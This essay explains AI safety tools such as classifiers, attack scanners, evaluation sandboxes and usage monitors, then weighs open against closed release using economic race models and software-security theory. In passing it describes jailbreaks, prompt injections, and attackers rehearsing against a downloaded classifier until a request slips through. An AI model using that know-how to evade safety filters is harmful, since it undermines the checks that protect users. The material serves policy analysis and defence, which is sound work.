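# Proprietary and shared safety tools in AI

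## What AI safety tools are, and what makes one open or closed

An AI safety tool is software, a model, a dataset or a test environment that people use to find, prevent or monitor harmful behaviour by an AI system or its users. A company that runs a public chatbot usually needs several, because it has to attack its own model to find weaknesses before the public uses it, and then catch dangerous requests as they arrive. Some companies keep these tools private or sell access to them online. Others publish them so that anyone can run them, read their code and change them. AI companies, governments and independent developers disagree about which practice makes AI systems safer, and for whom.

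### Five kinds of tool

A safety classifier is a model that labels text, images or actions as allowed or not under a stated policy. OpenAI offers one to other developers through its Moderation API, which their programs call over the internet. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how traditional classifiers are built. People collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content, label them under a policy, and train a model on the labels. The model learns the policy only indirectly, from what the unsafe examples have in common, so changing the policy means retraining the model. Every classifier lets some harmful items through and flags some harmless ones. The share of harmless items it flags is its false positive rate.

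Scanners test a model by attacking it. The best-known example is garak, free software backed by the chip maker NVIDIA. Outside contributors also help maintain it, according to NVIDIA's *garak*. Its probes send the model prompts that simulate attacks, and its detectors check the replies to determine whether an attack worked. The attacks include jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and prompt injections (hostile instructions that an attacker inserts into the model's input). Help Net Security's *Garak* (2025) notes that the scanner works on models from many suppliers. It can test a model whose maker discloses nothing, because it only needs to send text and process the replies.

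An evaluation environment holds the tasks, the scoring code and the isolated computers on which people test a model's abilities or behaviour. *Inspect*, written by the UK government's AI Security Institute, breaks an evaluation into a dataset of questions with target answers, "solvers" that put each question to the model and may prompt it to reason aloud and then criticise its own answer, and scorers that grade the result. In one demonstration, the model is told who moved an object while somebody else was out of the room, and is then asked where a character will look for it. When a test involves the model writing and running code, Inspect can confine that code to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

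Researchers who want to know why a model gave an answer need a tool for examining its internal workings. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that draws attribution graphs, which are partial maps of the steps that led a model to an output. A researcher can then change an internal feature on the map and see whether the output changes. The library requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can use it only on models whose developers have published them. Anthropic's demonstrations use small models from Google and Meta.

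Monitors watch a system once people are using it. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, the monitor that Anthropic built for its Claude models. A language model summarises each conversation, the software groups similar summaries into clusters, and the model gives each cluster a title that leaves out private details. Clio discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts. Analysts see the clusters but not the conversations. Anthropic used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing search-engine spam, a pattern that does not show up in any single conversation.

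### From in-house to jointly governed

AI tools can be open to many different degrees, and "open source" covers only one or two of them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels for generative AI systems: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. As a system becomes more open, outsiders can audit more of it and its maker has less control over it. Safety tools need a slightly different scale. It should give more weight to price, because many potential users are small organizations. It should also account for tools that firms share only within a group, and for whether outsiders have a say in how a published tool develops.

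Imagine a classifier called Sieve that flags requests for help with making weapons. As long as Sieve runs only in-house, only its maker's employees can run it, read it, retrain it or switch it off, and outsiders may not know that it exists. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, which checks the outputs of several of the company's products against written policies, also runs in-house, though OpenAI has described it publicly.

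Next the company sells Sieve as a hosted service. Customers send in text and get a label back. They can use Sieve for as long as they pay and the company lets them, but they cannot inspect the model itself, so they have to test it on examples and count the errors. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), François, Péran and colleagues point out that some hosted services withhold the probability behind each verdict. Customers then cannot compute average precision, a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks harmful items above harmless ones across all cut-off points. The company can also replace the model overnight under the same name. It can still see who is using Sieve and cut off anyone who abuses it, an ability it loses if it releases Sieve more openly.

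Making the service free lets hobby forums and start-ups use it but gives them no other power over it. If anything, free users are in a weaker position than paying ones, because they are less likely to have a contract that requires the company to warn them before it changes the service or shuts it down.

Suppose instead that the company gives a copy of Sieve to each member of a group of firms. Members can run and test it on their own machines, and an agreement among them settles who may modify it and how a member loses its rights. The tool remains closed to everyone else. Access to child-protection tools can also depend on approval. François and colleagues note that a platform needs Microsoft's permission to use PhotoDNA, which recognises known child-abuse images, and that the child-safety group Thorn must approve anyone who wants its dataset of abusive prompts. However, Solaiman warns that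 a maker cannot fully monitor whether approved users pass copies on.

With open weights, the public can download Sieve's trained parameters. Anybody with suitable hardware can run it, measure its false positive rate on their own data at any cut-off, and train it further. The company cannot recall the copies, even if it closes the download page. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, count this stability among the benefits of hosting a model locally, since the user keeps the same version and doesn't depend on anyone outside. They also stress that a released model is not necessarily usable, and estimate that the processors alone for Llama 3.1 405B, a very large general model from Meta, cost $200,000 or more. A classifier is usually much smaller, but somebody still has to install and maintain it. If the company keeps the training data private, a user who finds that Sieve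 makes errors on one dialect can measure the fault and perhaps correct it with further training, but cannot inspect the data to learn which labels caused it. OpenAI has released a version of its in-house approach with open weights under the name gpt-oss-safeguard.

Sieve's software becomes open source when the company also publishes the code under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and pass it on. Inspect has such a licence, called MIT, as Computing's *UK AI Safety Institute releases 'Inspect' toolset to evaluate AI models* reported. Anyone may then start a rival version of Sieve. The company still decides what goes into the official version, which most people will download, and can stop maintaining it at any time.

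At the final level of openness, the company gives up that monopoly too. Outsiders contribute changes, and written rules set out who settles disputes. Bertucio's *Open by Design* describes such an arrangement at ROOST, a non-profit that maintains open safety tools, where a committee of practitioners steps in if contributors cannot agree. No single firm can then withdraw Sieve, although the project can still end if its maintainers stop working on it.

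Real products often combine several levels of openness, and the code can be open while the material that makes it effective stays closed. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* announced a scanner, which Mozilla built on garak, with open code and 179 community probes. Mozilla also sells a managed edition with nearly 500 more probes for attacks that are not yet public. Platforms that run Osprey, an open rules engine that Discord wrote and gave to ROOST, likewise keep their own rules private. Bertucio argues that, for this reason, seeing the code is not enough to let an abuser evade detection.

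### Openness is not the same as dependence

People who argue about closed tools often fail to separate two worries. One is closure, which means that outsiders cannot inspect the tool. The other is concentration, which means that many organisations depend on the tool, so it may become a single point of failure, a component whose failure alone makes everything that depends on it fail. Either can occur without the other, since a firm may be the only user of its secret tool, and half an industry can depend on a tool that anyone may read.

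| | Few organisations depend on it | Many organisations depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | Clio, which Anthropic built for its own systems | The test environments of Irregular, a security firm that supplies several leading AI developers |
| **Open** | Coop, a content-review tool from ROOST | Inspect, on which other evaluators build their own tests |

Inspect's place in the right-hand column matters because a scoring bug in it could distort results at several evaluators that the public takes to be independent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* names METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate frontier models, among Inspect's users, along with other government bodies. Dependence can also be indirect. Help Net Security's *20 open-source cybersecurity tools to keep your team ready for anything* (2026) mentions that Trivy, an open scanner for software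 packages, runs inside other open tools such as DockSec. People who install DockSec may therefore depend on Trivy without having chosen it. Coop's place on the left is a guess based on little data. ROOST's GitHub page showed 56 stars, a rough count of interested developers, in June 2026. A tool can move between columns within a year without any change to its licence.

### Safety tools and general models

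The public argument about "open AI" is mostly about general models, which can write code, essays or instructions for nearly anything, and so can themselves be used to do harm. Solaiman observes that once developers publish such a model's weights, they can hardly track misuse, and users can more easily remove safeguards such as content filters. Solaiman and colleagues add that a malicious user can adapt a local copy and produce harmful output without anyone monitoring it.

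Sieve only returns a label, so downloading it gives no one a new ability to make a weapon. However, an attacker can use a downloaded copy to rehearse until a request gets through, then try that request on a firm that uses Sieve. Scanners and test sets carry a further risk because attackers can also use the working attacks they contain. These risks differ from those of releasing a general model, so an argument about one kind of release does not apply to the other. The distinction is less clear when a developer makes a classifier by further training a general model.

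A safety tool and the model it is used with can differ in openness. François and colleagues list closed tools that developers use with open models, such as the moderation service of the French company Mistral. They also list PAPILLON, an open system that removes private data from queries before they go to a closed model.

### The two claims

The first claim is that a closed tool gives its owner a reason to invest and a safety advantage, meaning that the owner's rate of harm is lower than its rivals' because they lack the tool.

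1. Good safety tools are expensive. They need labelled examples, specialist staff and computing power.
2. The tool lowers the rate of harm at the firm that runs it.
3. Rivals cannot soon build or buy something as good.
4. Attackers who cannot study the tool need more time and more attempts to get round it.
5. Customers, insurers or regulators notice the lower rate of harm and reward it.
6. If the firm had to publish the tool, rivals would collect the benefit without the expense, so the firm would spend less on the next one.

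The safety advantage depends only on the second and third premises, and the fourth enlarges it. The incentive also depends on the first, fifth and sixth. The fifth looks weak, because buyers cannot pay for less harm if they cannot measure it. The advantage is also relative, so a firm's lead can grow because its rivals become less safe, even if the firm becomes no safer.

The second claim is that keeping safety tools closed leaves others less safe, leads people to duplicate work and prevents outsiders from checking the tools. Any one of these arguments could be wrong without undermining the others.

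The safety argument for sharing tools depends on firms facing much the same abuse, so that a tool that works at one would work at another. It also depends on the other firms having no adequate substitute and adopting the tool if they could. Mozilla concludes that proprietary tools would make its own team "marginally stronger while leaving the broader internet weaker". When Discord gave away its tool Osprey, Savannah Badalich, Discord's head of product policy, said in an announcement by ROOST (2025) that safety tools should be a shared foundation and not a competitive advantage.

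Miller and Ayu say in *Osprey* that nearly every online platform meets the same problems and that many have to rebuild the tools from scratch. The UK AI Security Institute describes the same wasted effort among teams that test models. This counts against closed tools only if the repeated work adds little, and it may add more than that, because two teams that build separately may catch different things. Publishing tools does not automatically end duplication either, since François and colleagues find duplicated, incompatible tools in the young market for open ones.

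The simplest argument for open tools is that outsiders can check them. Outsiders who cannot run a tool freely have to take the owner's word for how often it errs, on whose speech it errs, and whether it changed last month. A defender of closed tools will answer that the owner can give auditors access under contract. The strongest form of the argument therefore depends on two further claims, that auditors picked by the owner are not enough and that competent people do examine a tool when it is open.

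The two claims are compatible, as an example with invented numbers shows. Five firms of equal size each let through 6 harmful replies per 10,000 requests. One of them builds a safety tool called Sieve, keeps it secret and lowers its rate to 2. If it had published Sieve, all five firms could have used it, but attackers could have practiced against a copy, and each firm's rate would be 3. Secrecy therefore makes the owner safer (2 instead of 3) and gives it a wide lead over its rivals, but it leaves each of the other four firms with twice as many harmful replies (6 instead of 3). The five rates add up to 26 with Sieve closed and 15 with Sieve open.

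The incentive to build Sieve can reverse that result. If the firm would build Sieve only if it could keep it, requiring publication would leave all five firms at 6, for a total of 30 instead of 26. Let *p* be the chance that the firm builds Sieve even though it must publish it, and assume that it certainly builds it if it can keep it. The expected total under publication is 15*p* + 30(1 − *p*), or 30 − 15*p*, which is below 26 when *p* exceeds 4/15, about 27%. That threshold rises if secrecy contributes more to Sieve's effectiveness, if the other firms lack the staff to run a published tool, or if they already have something nearly as good. The calculation also leaves out when the failures happen. If all five firms run Sieve, they share its blind spots, and an attacker who finds one can use it against all of them on the same day.

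## What economic models say about sharing safety tools

### Costly to make, cheap to copy

The maker of a safety tool pays most of its cost before anyone uses it. A second copy costs almost nothing, and a rival can run it without limiting the original firm's use of the tool. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves as much for everyone else and people benefit whether or not they helped pay for it. Econlib's *Defense* gives the standard example of national defence, which protects residents who pay no taxes along with those who do. Everyone then has a reason to wait for others to pay, which economists call free riding.

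A published safety tool fits this definition, but a closed one doesn't because its owner can refuse to supply it. Even so, a closed tool provides some benefit to outsiders. When a firm blocks a fraudster, it protects the people he would have cheated, few of whom are its customers.

Suppose a hypothetical classifier costs $10 million to build and would save each of three firms $6 million in fraud losses and legal claims. The firms would save $18 million in total, so building it would leave them $8 million better off as a group. But a firm that builds it and gives it away spends $10 million to save $6 million. If each firm waits for another to build it, nobody does.

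Secrecy alone does not solve this, because the owner of a secret classifier also saves only $6 million and needs another $4 million to break even. It might win business from rivals with worse safety records, or sell access to the other two firms for $4 million each, which would bring its gain to $14 million and leave the buyers better off too. Or the three firms could split the cost and each keep a copy. However, selling access excludes any firm to which the tool is worth less than the price. A start-up that would save $1 million will not pay $4 million, even though its copy would cost the seller almost nothing.

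### The sum, the weakest member and the best member

How much sharing helps depends on how the firms' separate efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three cases in 1983, and Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) applies them to computer systems, using a city's walls as an illustration. Safety depends on the sum of all efforts if a wall's strength comes from the combined work of its builders. It depends on the weakest effort if attackers will come over the lowest stretch of the wall, and on the strongest effort if the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

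Suppose three firms of equal size, A, B and C, have tools that stop 90%, 60% and 30% of the harms they encounter. A shares its tool. B and C have less skilled staff and cannot run it quite as well, so each stops 80%.

| Share of harms stopped | Before sharing | After sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 90% | 90% |
| Firm B | 60% | 80% |
| Firm C | 30% | 80% |
| Average | 60% | 83% |
| Weakest | 30% | 80% |
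| Best | 90% | 90% |

Sharing adds 23 points to the average, 50 to the weakest firm and nothing to the best one. If publication also let attackers practise against the tool, and A fell to 85%, the average would still rise to 82% and the weakest to 80%, but the best would be worse than before. The value of sharing therefore depends largely on which row of the table describes the harm in question.

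The harms from spam, scams and harassment are mostly additive. If A blocks a thousand fraudulent messages, there are a thousand fewer in the world, as long as the fraudsters don't move to C.

Help with building a weapon is closer to the weakest-member case, since a determined person needs only one model to help. Suppose he tries the same request once at each firm, and the firms' tools err independently. The chance that all three stop him is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 16%, before sharing and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 58%, after. In practice, firms that run the same tool miss the same kinds of requests, which brings the chance that all three stop a single request closer to 80%.

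The best-member case fits discoveries. If one team finds a trick that breaks most chatbots, or a training method that prevents some dangerous behaviour, nobody needs to find it again, but the group benefits only if the team tells the others. The bottom row of the table stays the same because sharing cannot make A any better. The row therefore doesn't show that B's and C's users get nothing from A's 90% while A keeps the tool to itself.

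Varian also works out how much effort each firm will choose. Let *x* be a firm's effort, *c* the cost of a unit of effort, *v* the value to the firm of a working system, and *P* the probability that the system works. Each firm chooses *x* to maximise *vP* − *cx*.

- When efforts add up, a firm keeps working until *vP*′ = *c*, where *P*′ is the gain in reliability from one more unit of effort. The firm with the highest ratio of value to cost does all the work, and the others free ride. It does too little, because it ignores what the others gain. With *n* identical firms and *v* and *c* both equal to 1, it stops at *P*′ = 1, when the group would want it to continue until *P*′ = 1/*n*. The shortfall therefore grows with the number of firms.
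- When the weakest member decides, effort above the lowest level is wasted, so the firms match each other. The firm with the lowest ratio of value to cost sets the level for everyone. If the firms are identical, they can reach the best level for the group without any outside pressure.
- When the best member decides, one firm does all the work, as when efforts add up, and again it does too little.

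A shared tool lowers *c* for the firms that receive it. In the weakest-member case, this raises reliability for everyone, because the firm with the highest safety costs was limiting the others' reliability. When efforts add up, Varian's equations imply that lowering the free riders' costs changes nothing until one of them can do the work more cheaply than the leader. Sharing helps more in the three-firm example, because each firm's tool protects its own users and A's effort cannot replace C's.

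The number of firms also matters when their costs differ. If firms enter the market at random, a larger group is likely to include firms with both lower and higher safety costs than a smaller one. Varian concludes that larger systems are more reliable when reliability depends on total effort, and less reliable when it depends on the weakest member. Harms such as weapon-building depend on the weakest firm, so the case for giving tools away gets stronger as more companies offer capable models.

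Laboratory experiments support part of this theory. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had players contribute in turn to a common good under each of the three rules. The results strongly confirmed their prediction that free riding would be lowest under the weakest-member rule and highest under the best-member rule. For AI, this suggests that discoveries are the safety work firms are most likely to leave to others, which is a problem because one good discovery would serve them all.

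### The case for keeping a tool private

The simplest argument is that a firm that can earn money from one tool will spend more on the next. The figures above partly support this, since the $10 million classifier needs income beyond what it saves its maker in prevented losses.

However, the effect on others depends on where the income comes from. Suppose the maker keeps the classifier secret and takes $5 million of business from its rivals. It spends $10 million and gains $11 million, so it goes ahead. The rivals lose the $5 million, so the three firms together have spent $10 million to save $6 million. These figures leave out the benefit to the customers who switched to a safer service. If the maker sells access instead, it covers its costs and all three firms get the protection. The argument from returns therefore supports charging for a tool more than it supports hiding it.

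Customers might also pay more for a safer product, although secrecy makes it harder for them to recognise one. The law could reward safety too, without letting firms keep their safety tools secret. Varian shows that when safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the party that can prevent failures most cheaply will make the right effort if it is fined an amount equal to the other parties' losses. When safety depends on whoever makes the least effort, a court has to set a standard of care and charge those who fall below it. A freely available tool would make such a standard easier to impose, because no firm could plead that compliance was too expensive.

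A careful firm with a lead over its rivals has time to stop and test, whereas a firm with a competitor close behind feels that it doesn't. If a private safety tool gives a careful firm that lead, publishing the tool might make everyone less safe. Economists and political scientists have built several models of such races.

### What a firm does with a lead

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the assumptions. Each of *n* teams chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and a team that cuts its safety improves its chance of winning. Only the winner's safety counts. If the winner has chosen a level of 0.7, the world avoids disaster with probability 0.7. The teams also have a degree of enmity, *e*. When *e* is 0, a team is as happy for a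 rival to win safely as to win itself, and when *e* is 1 it regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster. If *S* is the expected safety of the winner and all the teams are equally likely to win, the expected payoff to each is

*S* × [1/*n* + (1 − *e*)(*n* − 1)/*n*].

With three teams, this equals *S* if there is no enmity and *S*/3 if there is full enmity. A fully hostile team has two-thirds less to lose from a disaster, so it takes more risks to win.

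In *Racing to the Precipice*, more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The model also adds a fourth case to Hirshleifer's three, in which the group is as safe as the member that finishes first. If C wins the race in the three-firm example, safety is 30% without sharing and 80% with it. But that calculation holds the firms' behaviour fixed, whereas teams in the model choose how much safety to give up. The model also doesn't include a safety tool that teams could share or withhold.

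A lead does not always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gain technical knowledge at random and decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait. A more capable version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to win even by cutting corners, a gap is safer than a close race. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, a gap is more dangerous because the laggard gambles to catch up. The argument for a protected lead therefore holds only for some gaps and some rivals. The lead in this model is also one of technical knowledge, and a private classifier creates such a lead only if it lets its owner move faster at the same level of risk.

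Slowing down can reduce even a comfortable leader's chance of winning a commercial prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates how large that reduction could be. In its model, three labs compete through the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, and a lab that arrives early has a better chance of winning the prize. Gan's inputs are assumptions, including a 75% chance of catastrophe when all three labs go at full speed. With these inputs, a lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize 55% of the time. If it uses the whole year for caution, its chance falls to one in three.

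Gan measures the pressure to hurry by asking how much risk a month's delay would have to remove before a lab would accept the delay. For labs under a common rule the answer is the discount rate *r*, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. For a lab in a race it is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of labs, *κ* measures how far early arrival improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs this comes to 8.3% a month. The term *Nr* is free riding again. Each lab bears only a third of the risk that its speed adds, so it needs three times the reduction to justify a delay. But that accounts for only 0.75 points, and the contest for the prize supplies the rest. One lab that slows to the coordinated pace by itself brings the risk down from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of what a rule binding all three would achieve. A private lead that lets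 one careful firm slow down is worth something in this model, but much less than the argument for it suggests.

One of Gan's results is that if every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. This could easily mislead people who favour open tools, because the result concerns discoveries about how to build stronger models, and sharing a classifier doesn't change the competition to build them.

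Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about restraint. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop, from zero to full speed, while a safety threshold advances at a constant fraction *g* of full speed. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability is above the threshold. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is intermediate, racing and "pacing" are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its plan alone. Under pacing, a leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold, then stops until the threshold or its rival catches up. If the danger is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not.

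Faster safety progress favours pacing, partly because firms give up less by waiting for safety when it moves quickly. Two firms that start level on the threshold and stay on it forever are each worth 1/(*r* − *gk*) times their current profit, where *r* is the discount rate, *g* is the speed of safety progress, and *k* is the rate at which profits would grow if both firms developed at full speed. If *r* is 10% and *k* is 5%, each firm is worth about 11 times its profit when *g* is 0.2 and about 17 times when *g* is 0.8. Shared tools would help to the extent that they raise *g*, but they would not guarantee restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost full speed. They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities for a time, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

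Shared evaluation environments let firms measure one another's models on the same scale. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams that know more about each other run greater risks. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that such information can either raise or lower risk. They explain that a competitor that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, while one that learns it is far behind may give up. Shared evaluations could therefore ease a race or intensify it, depending on how close the firms turn out to be.

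A better argument for holding a tool back is that its owner can trade it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which a leader shares technical discoveries and a laggard agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology. The pact is self-enforcing because each side would lose by breaking it. When the rewards of winning are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too wide nor too narrow. A firm that publishes its tool unconditionally can no longer trade it in such a pact. But the owner must eventually share the tool to complete the trade, so this argument cannot justify permanent secrecy.

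*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make firms more likely to cooperate on safety, though it offers no formal model. Cooperation is more likely when firms trust each other, gain a lot if all of them are careful, lose a lot if none is, lose little by being careful when another firm cheats, and gain little by cheating themselves. Free tools help most with the careful firm's loss, because they reduce what it spends on safety, but they don't shrink the prize that tempts other firms to cheat.

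More competitors may also speed up the race. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes another model from 2026, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn. According to Gan's summary, dividing the industry among more firms in that model shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. Free safety tools could in principle draw in new competitors by lowering their costs, but this effect is probably small at the frontier, where computing power dominates the budget.

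### Does cheaper safety invite more risk?

GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* opens with a puzzling scenario. Researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems safer and tell every company and government about it, but several years later the systems in use are as risky as before.

Better safety tools may not make AI safer because of risk compensation, the tendency of people to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains this effect with a model by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe. In the model, a curve shows the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough raises the curve, so a company that keeps its performance the same becomes safer. But the company can instead use the improvement to build something more powerful at the old level of risk,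 and it probably will if its rivals are doing so, which means competition can eliminate the entire safety benefit.

The three-firm example shows how large this response would have to be for sharing to increase harm. Here, a firm's harm is its exposure (the number of dangerous requests it receives) times the share its tool fails to stop. At an exposure of 1 each, B and C cause harm of 0.4 and 0.7 with their own tools, or 1.1 in total. With A's tool, they cause 0.2 each, or 0.4 in total. If their exposure grows by the same factor, sharing increases harm only when that factor exceeds 2.75 (1.1 ÷ 0.4). Growth that would have happened anyway doesn't count against sharing.

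With a less effective tool, a much smaller rise in exposure would cancel the gain. If A's tool had raised B from 60% to 65% and C from 30% to 35%, their combined harm would have fallen from 1.1 to 1.0, and a 10% rise in exposure would have brought it back to 1.1. Exposure also has to reflect how bad the harms are. A firm that receives the same number of dangerous requests as before, but answers them with a much more capable model, has increased its exposure.

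In the trade-off models, small safety improvements are the most likely to backfire. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, safety gains can increase total risk until safety reaches a certain level, after which they always reduce it. Stafford and colleagues find that this level is higher when enmity is low, because a less hostile rival needs a larger safety gain before it will deploy a riskier version. If commercial firms are less hostile to each other than rival states are, this is a reason not to release modest tools on the assumption that they will reduce risk. However, the states in that model compete for a single decisive advantage, which does not describe most chatbot markets well.

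Modeling Cooperation reports that an outright increase in risk requires two restrictive assumptions in the Trager model, and calls it "highly unlikely to apply in practice". In the model, a company that already pushes performance as far as it can has no way to turn extra safety into more speed, so any safety improvement there reduces risk. Careless companies are the most likely to be in this position, so the most worrying recipients of a free safety tool may be the ones that lose the least of its benefit to extra speed.

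*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling subsidies for computing power. Under many assumptions, a funder does better to subsidise the less safety-conscious developer, because the more careful one will not give up as much safety to compete. Whether cheaper computing power raises or lowers safety depends on whether safety or performance improves faster with additional computing power. A classifier is better to share than computing power because a firm cannot use it directly to train a stronger model.

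Gan gives figures for partial erosion from a model in which each lab puts 5% of its computing power into safety research. If that research becomes 25% more productive and the labs do not speed up, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. But the labs do speed up, raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the risk falls only to 66%. Over the range of improvements Gan tries, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. If B and C lost the same fraction of their improvement, their harm would fall from 1.1 to about 0.6 rather than to 0.4. They would lose a real part of the benefit, but exposure would still be far below the 2.75-fold growth at which sharing backfires. The comparison is rough because Gan models a single catastrophe, not a stream of small harms.

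Gan's range is not a measurement. *Notes on risk compensation* works through the effect using an AI lab as its example, but leaves open whether the effect is large or small for AI. The theory supports discounting the benefits of sharing, but does not establish by how much.

### What the models leave to data

The argument from returns depends on whether a firm would have built its tool without expecting to keep it, and none of these models includes that decision. Gan fixes the share of resources that labs put into safety, Fudenberg and Koh let safety advance at a set rate, and the Trager model starts from a breakthrough that already exists. To study the decision, a researcher would have to compare what firms spent on tools they expected to keep with what they spent on tools they planned to release, and find out who paid.

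The figure of 80% for B and C is also an assumption, and the case for sharing depends heavily on it. If the two firms could raise themselves only to 65% and 35%, they would gain little, and a small change in their behaviour would eliminate that gain. Researchers could replace the assumption with a measurement by testing the same tool at several firms, on each firm's own traffic. To see how much exposure responds to the tool, they could record how many requests each firm handles, and what its models can do, before and after it adopts the tool. They would need to compare these firms with similar ones that did not adopt it, because the whole industry is growing.

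Which of Hirshleifer's cases applies depends on whether abusers move from one firm to another. If people banned at A soon turn up at C, the weakest firm matters most, and the average across firms is a poor guide to anyone's safety. No single firm can tell from its own logs whether abusers are moving this way.

Varian also adds an attacker whose effort cancels out the defender's, and compares the two sides' ratios of cost to benefit. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter him. If the attacker's is lower, the defender has to make the maximum effort and the attacker continues to attack. Publishing a tool lowers the cost of defence for the firms that adopt it, and may lower the cost of attack for anyone who studies it. Whether publishing helps the defender depends on which cost falls further, and the model takes both as given.

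## Whether secrecy makes a safety tool stronger: evidence from software security

Security specialists have argued for decades about whether publishing the source code of ordinary software helps defenders or attackers more, and have collected data on the question.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the opposite claim

The argument began with ciphers. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key, a short secret that its users can change at will. An army can replace a lost key the same day, but if it relies on a secret design, it has to replace the whole system once a spy or a captured machine gives the design away. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers can still keep a design unpublished, but they should not depend on it staying secret, and they should keep the secrets they do need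 small and easy to replace.

Many software makers have claimed that hidden code is harder to attack because attackers cannot study it. Supporters of open-source software reply that more readers find more bugs, which defenders can then fix. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson showed that both effects could be real and cancel each other out.

### Why openness might make no difference

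Anderson used reliability-growth theory, which engineers developed to predict how software improves as people test it and remove bugs. He set out a fuller version of the argument, in five steps, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005).

1. A random test triggers each bug at some rate *ε*. Rare bugs outnumber common ones, and in the model the density of bugs with rate *ε* is *k*/*ε*, where *k* is smaller for better code.
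2. Testers remove every bug they find. A bug with rate *ε* survives *t* tests with probability e^(−*εt*).
3. Adding up the rates of the surviving bugs gives ∫ *ε* · (*k*/*ε*) · e^(−*εt*) d*ε* = *k*/*t*. Twice as much testing therefore halves the chance that the next test finds a flaw.
4. Hiding the code makes each bug *λ* times harder to find. If the testers could read the code and the attackers cannot, the attackers' success rate falls to *k*/(*λt*).
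5. If the testers couldn't read the code either, their *t* tests did the work of only *t*/*λ*. An attacker with the code would find flaws at a rate of *λk*/*t*. An attacker without it is *λ* times slower, which brings the rate back to *k*/*t*.

Suppose *k* is 1 and *λ* is 5. Anderson cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature software. If testers spend 10,000 hours with the code, an attacker who also has the code needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw. If neither side has the code, the testers' 10,000 hours are as effective as 2,000 hours with it. The attacker is also five times slower, so again needs about 10,000 hours.

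A firm with an in-house classifier looks more like step 4 than step 5, since its staff can inspect everything and attackers can only send it text. Anderson expects this advantage to disappear quickly for commercial software, because dozens of staff test it with the code for some months and then tens of thousands of outsiders test it without the code. An in-house classifier doesn't have that many outside testers, so the firm's advantage could last.

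The same formula gives the amount of outside testing needed to make publication worthwhile. If the staff do *s* hours of testing and publication would add *u* hours of testing by outsiders who report what they find, attackers succeed at a rate of *k*/(*λs*) if the tool stays closed and *k*/(*s* + *u*) if it is published. Publication makes the tool safer only if *u* is greater than (*λ* − 1)*s*. With *λ* at 5, outsiders have to do more than four times as much testing as the staff. A popular tool from a small company might attract that much, but an obscure tool probably won't.

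### What breaks the tie

The theorem assumes that there are enough bugs for averages to work, that the bugs are independent and alike in distribution, that people find them at random, and that somebody fixes each one immediately. Anderson lists more than a dozen ways in which real systems depart from this. The most important for safety tools are:

- Who looks. Volunteers tend to skip dull parts such as device drivers, where a hostile government can concentrate its effort. Evaluators whom the vendor pays are often much worse at finding flaws than people who want to break the system. When Sky-TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, German students who could no longer watch it legally put considerable energy into defeating the encryption.
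- How good the code was to begin with. Programmers may take more care if they expect strangers to read their work. Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year when Anderson wrote, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users to test it. He infers that better code or better bug reports made up the difference for Linux.
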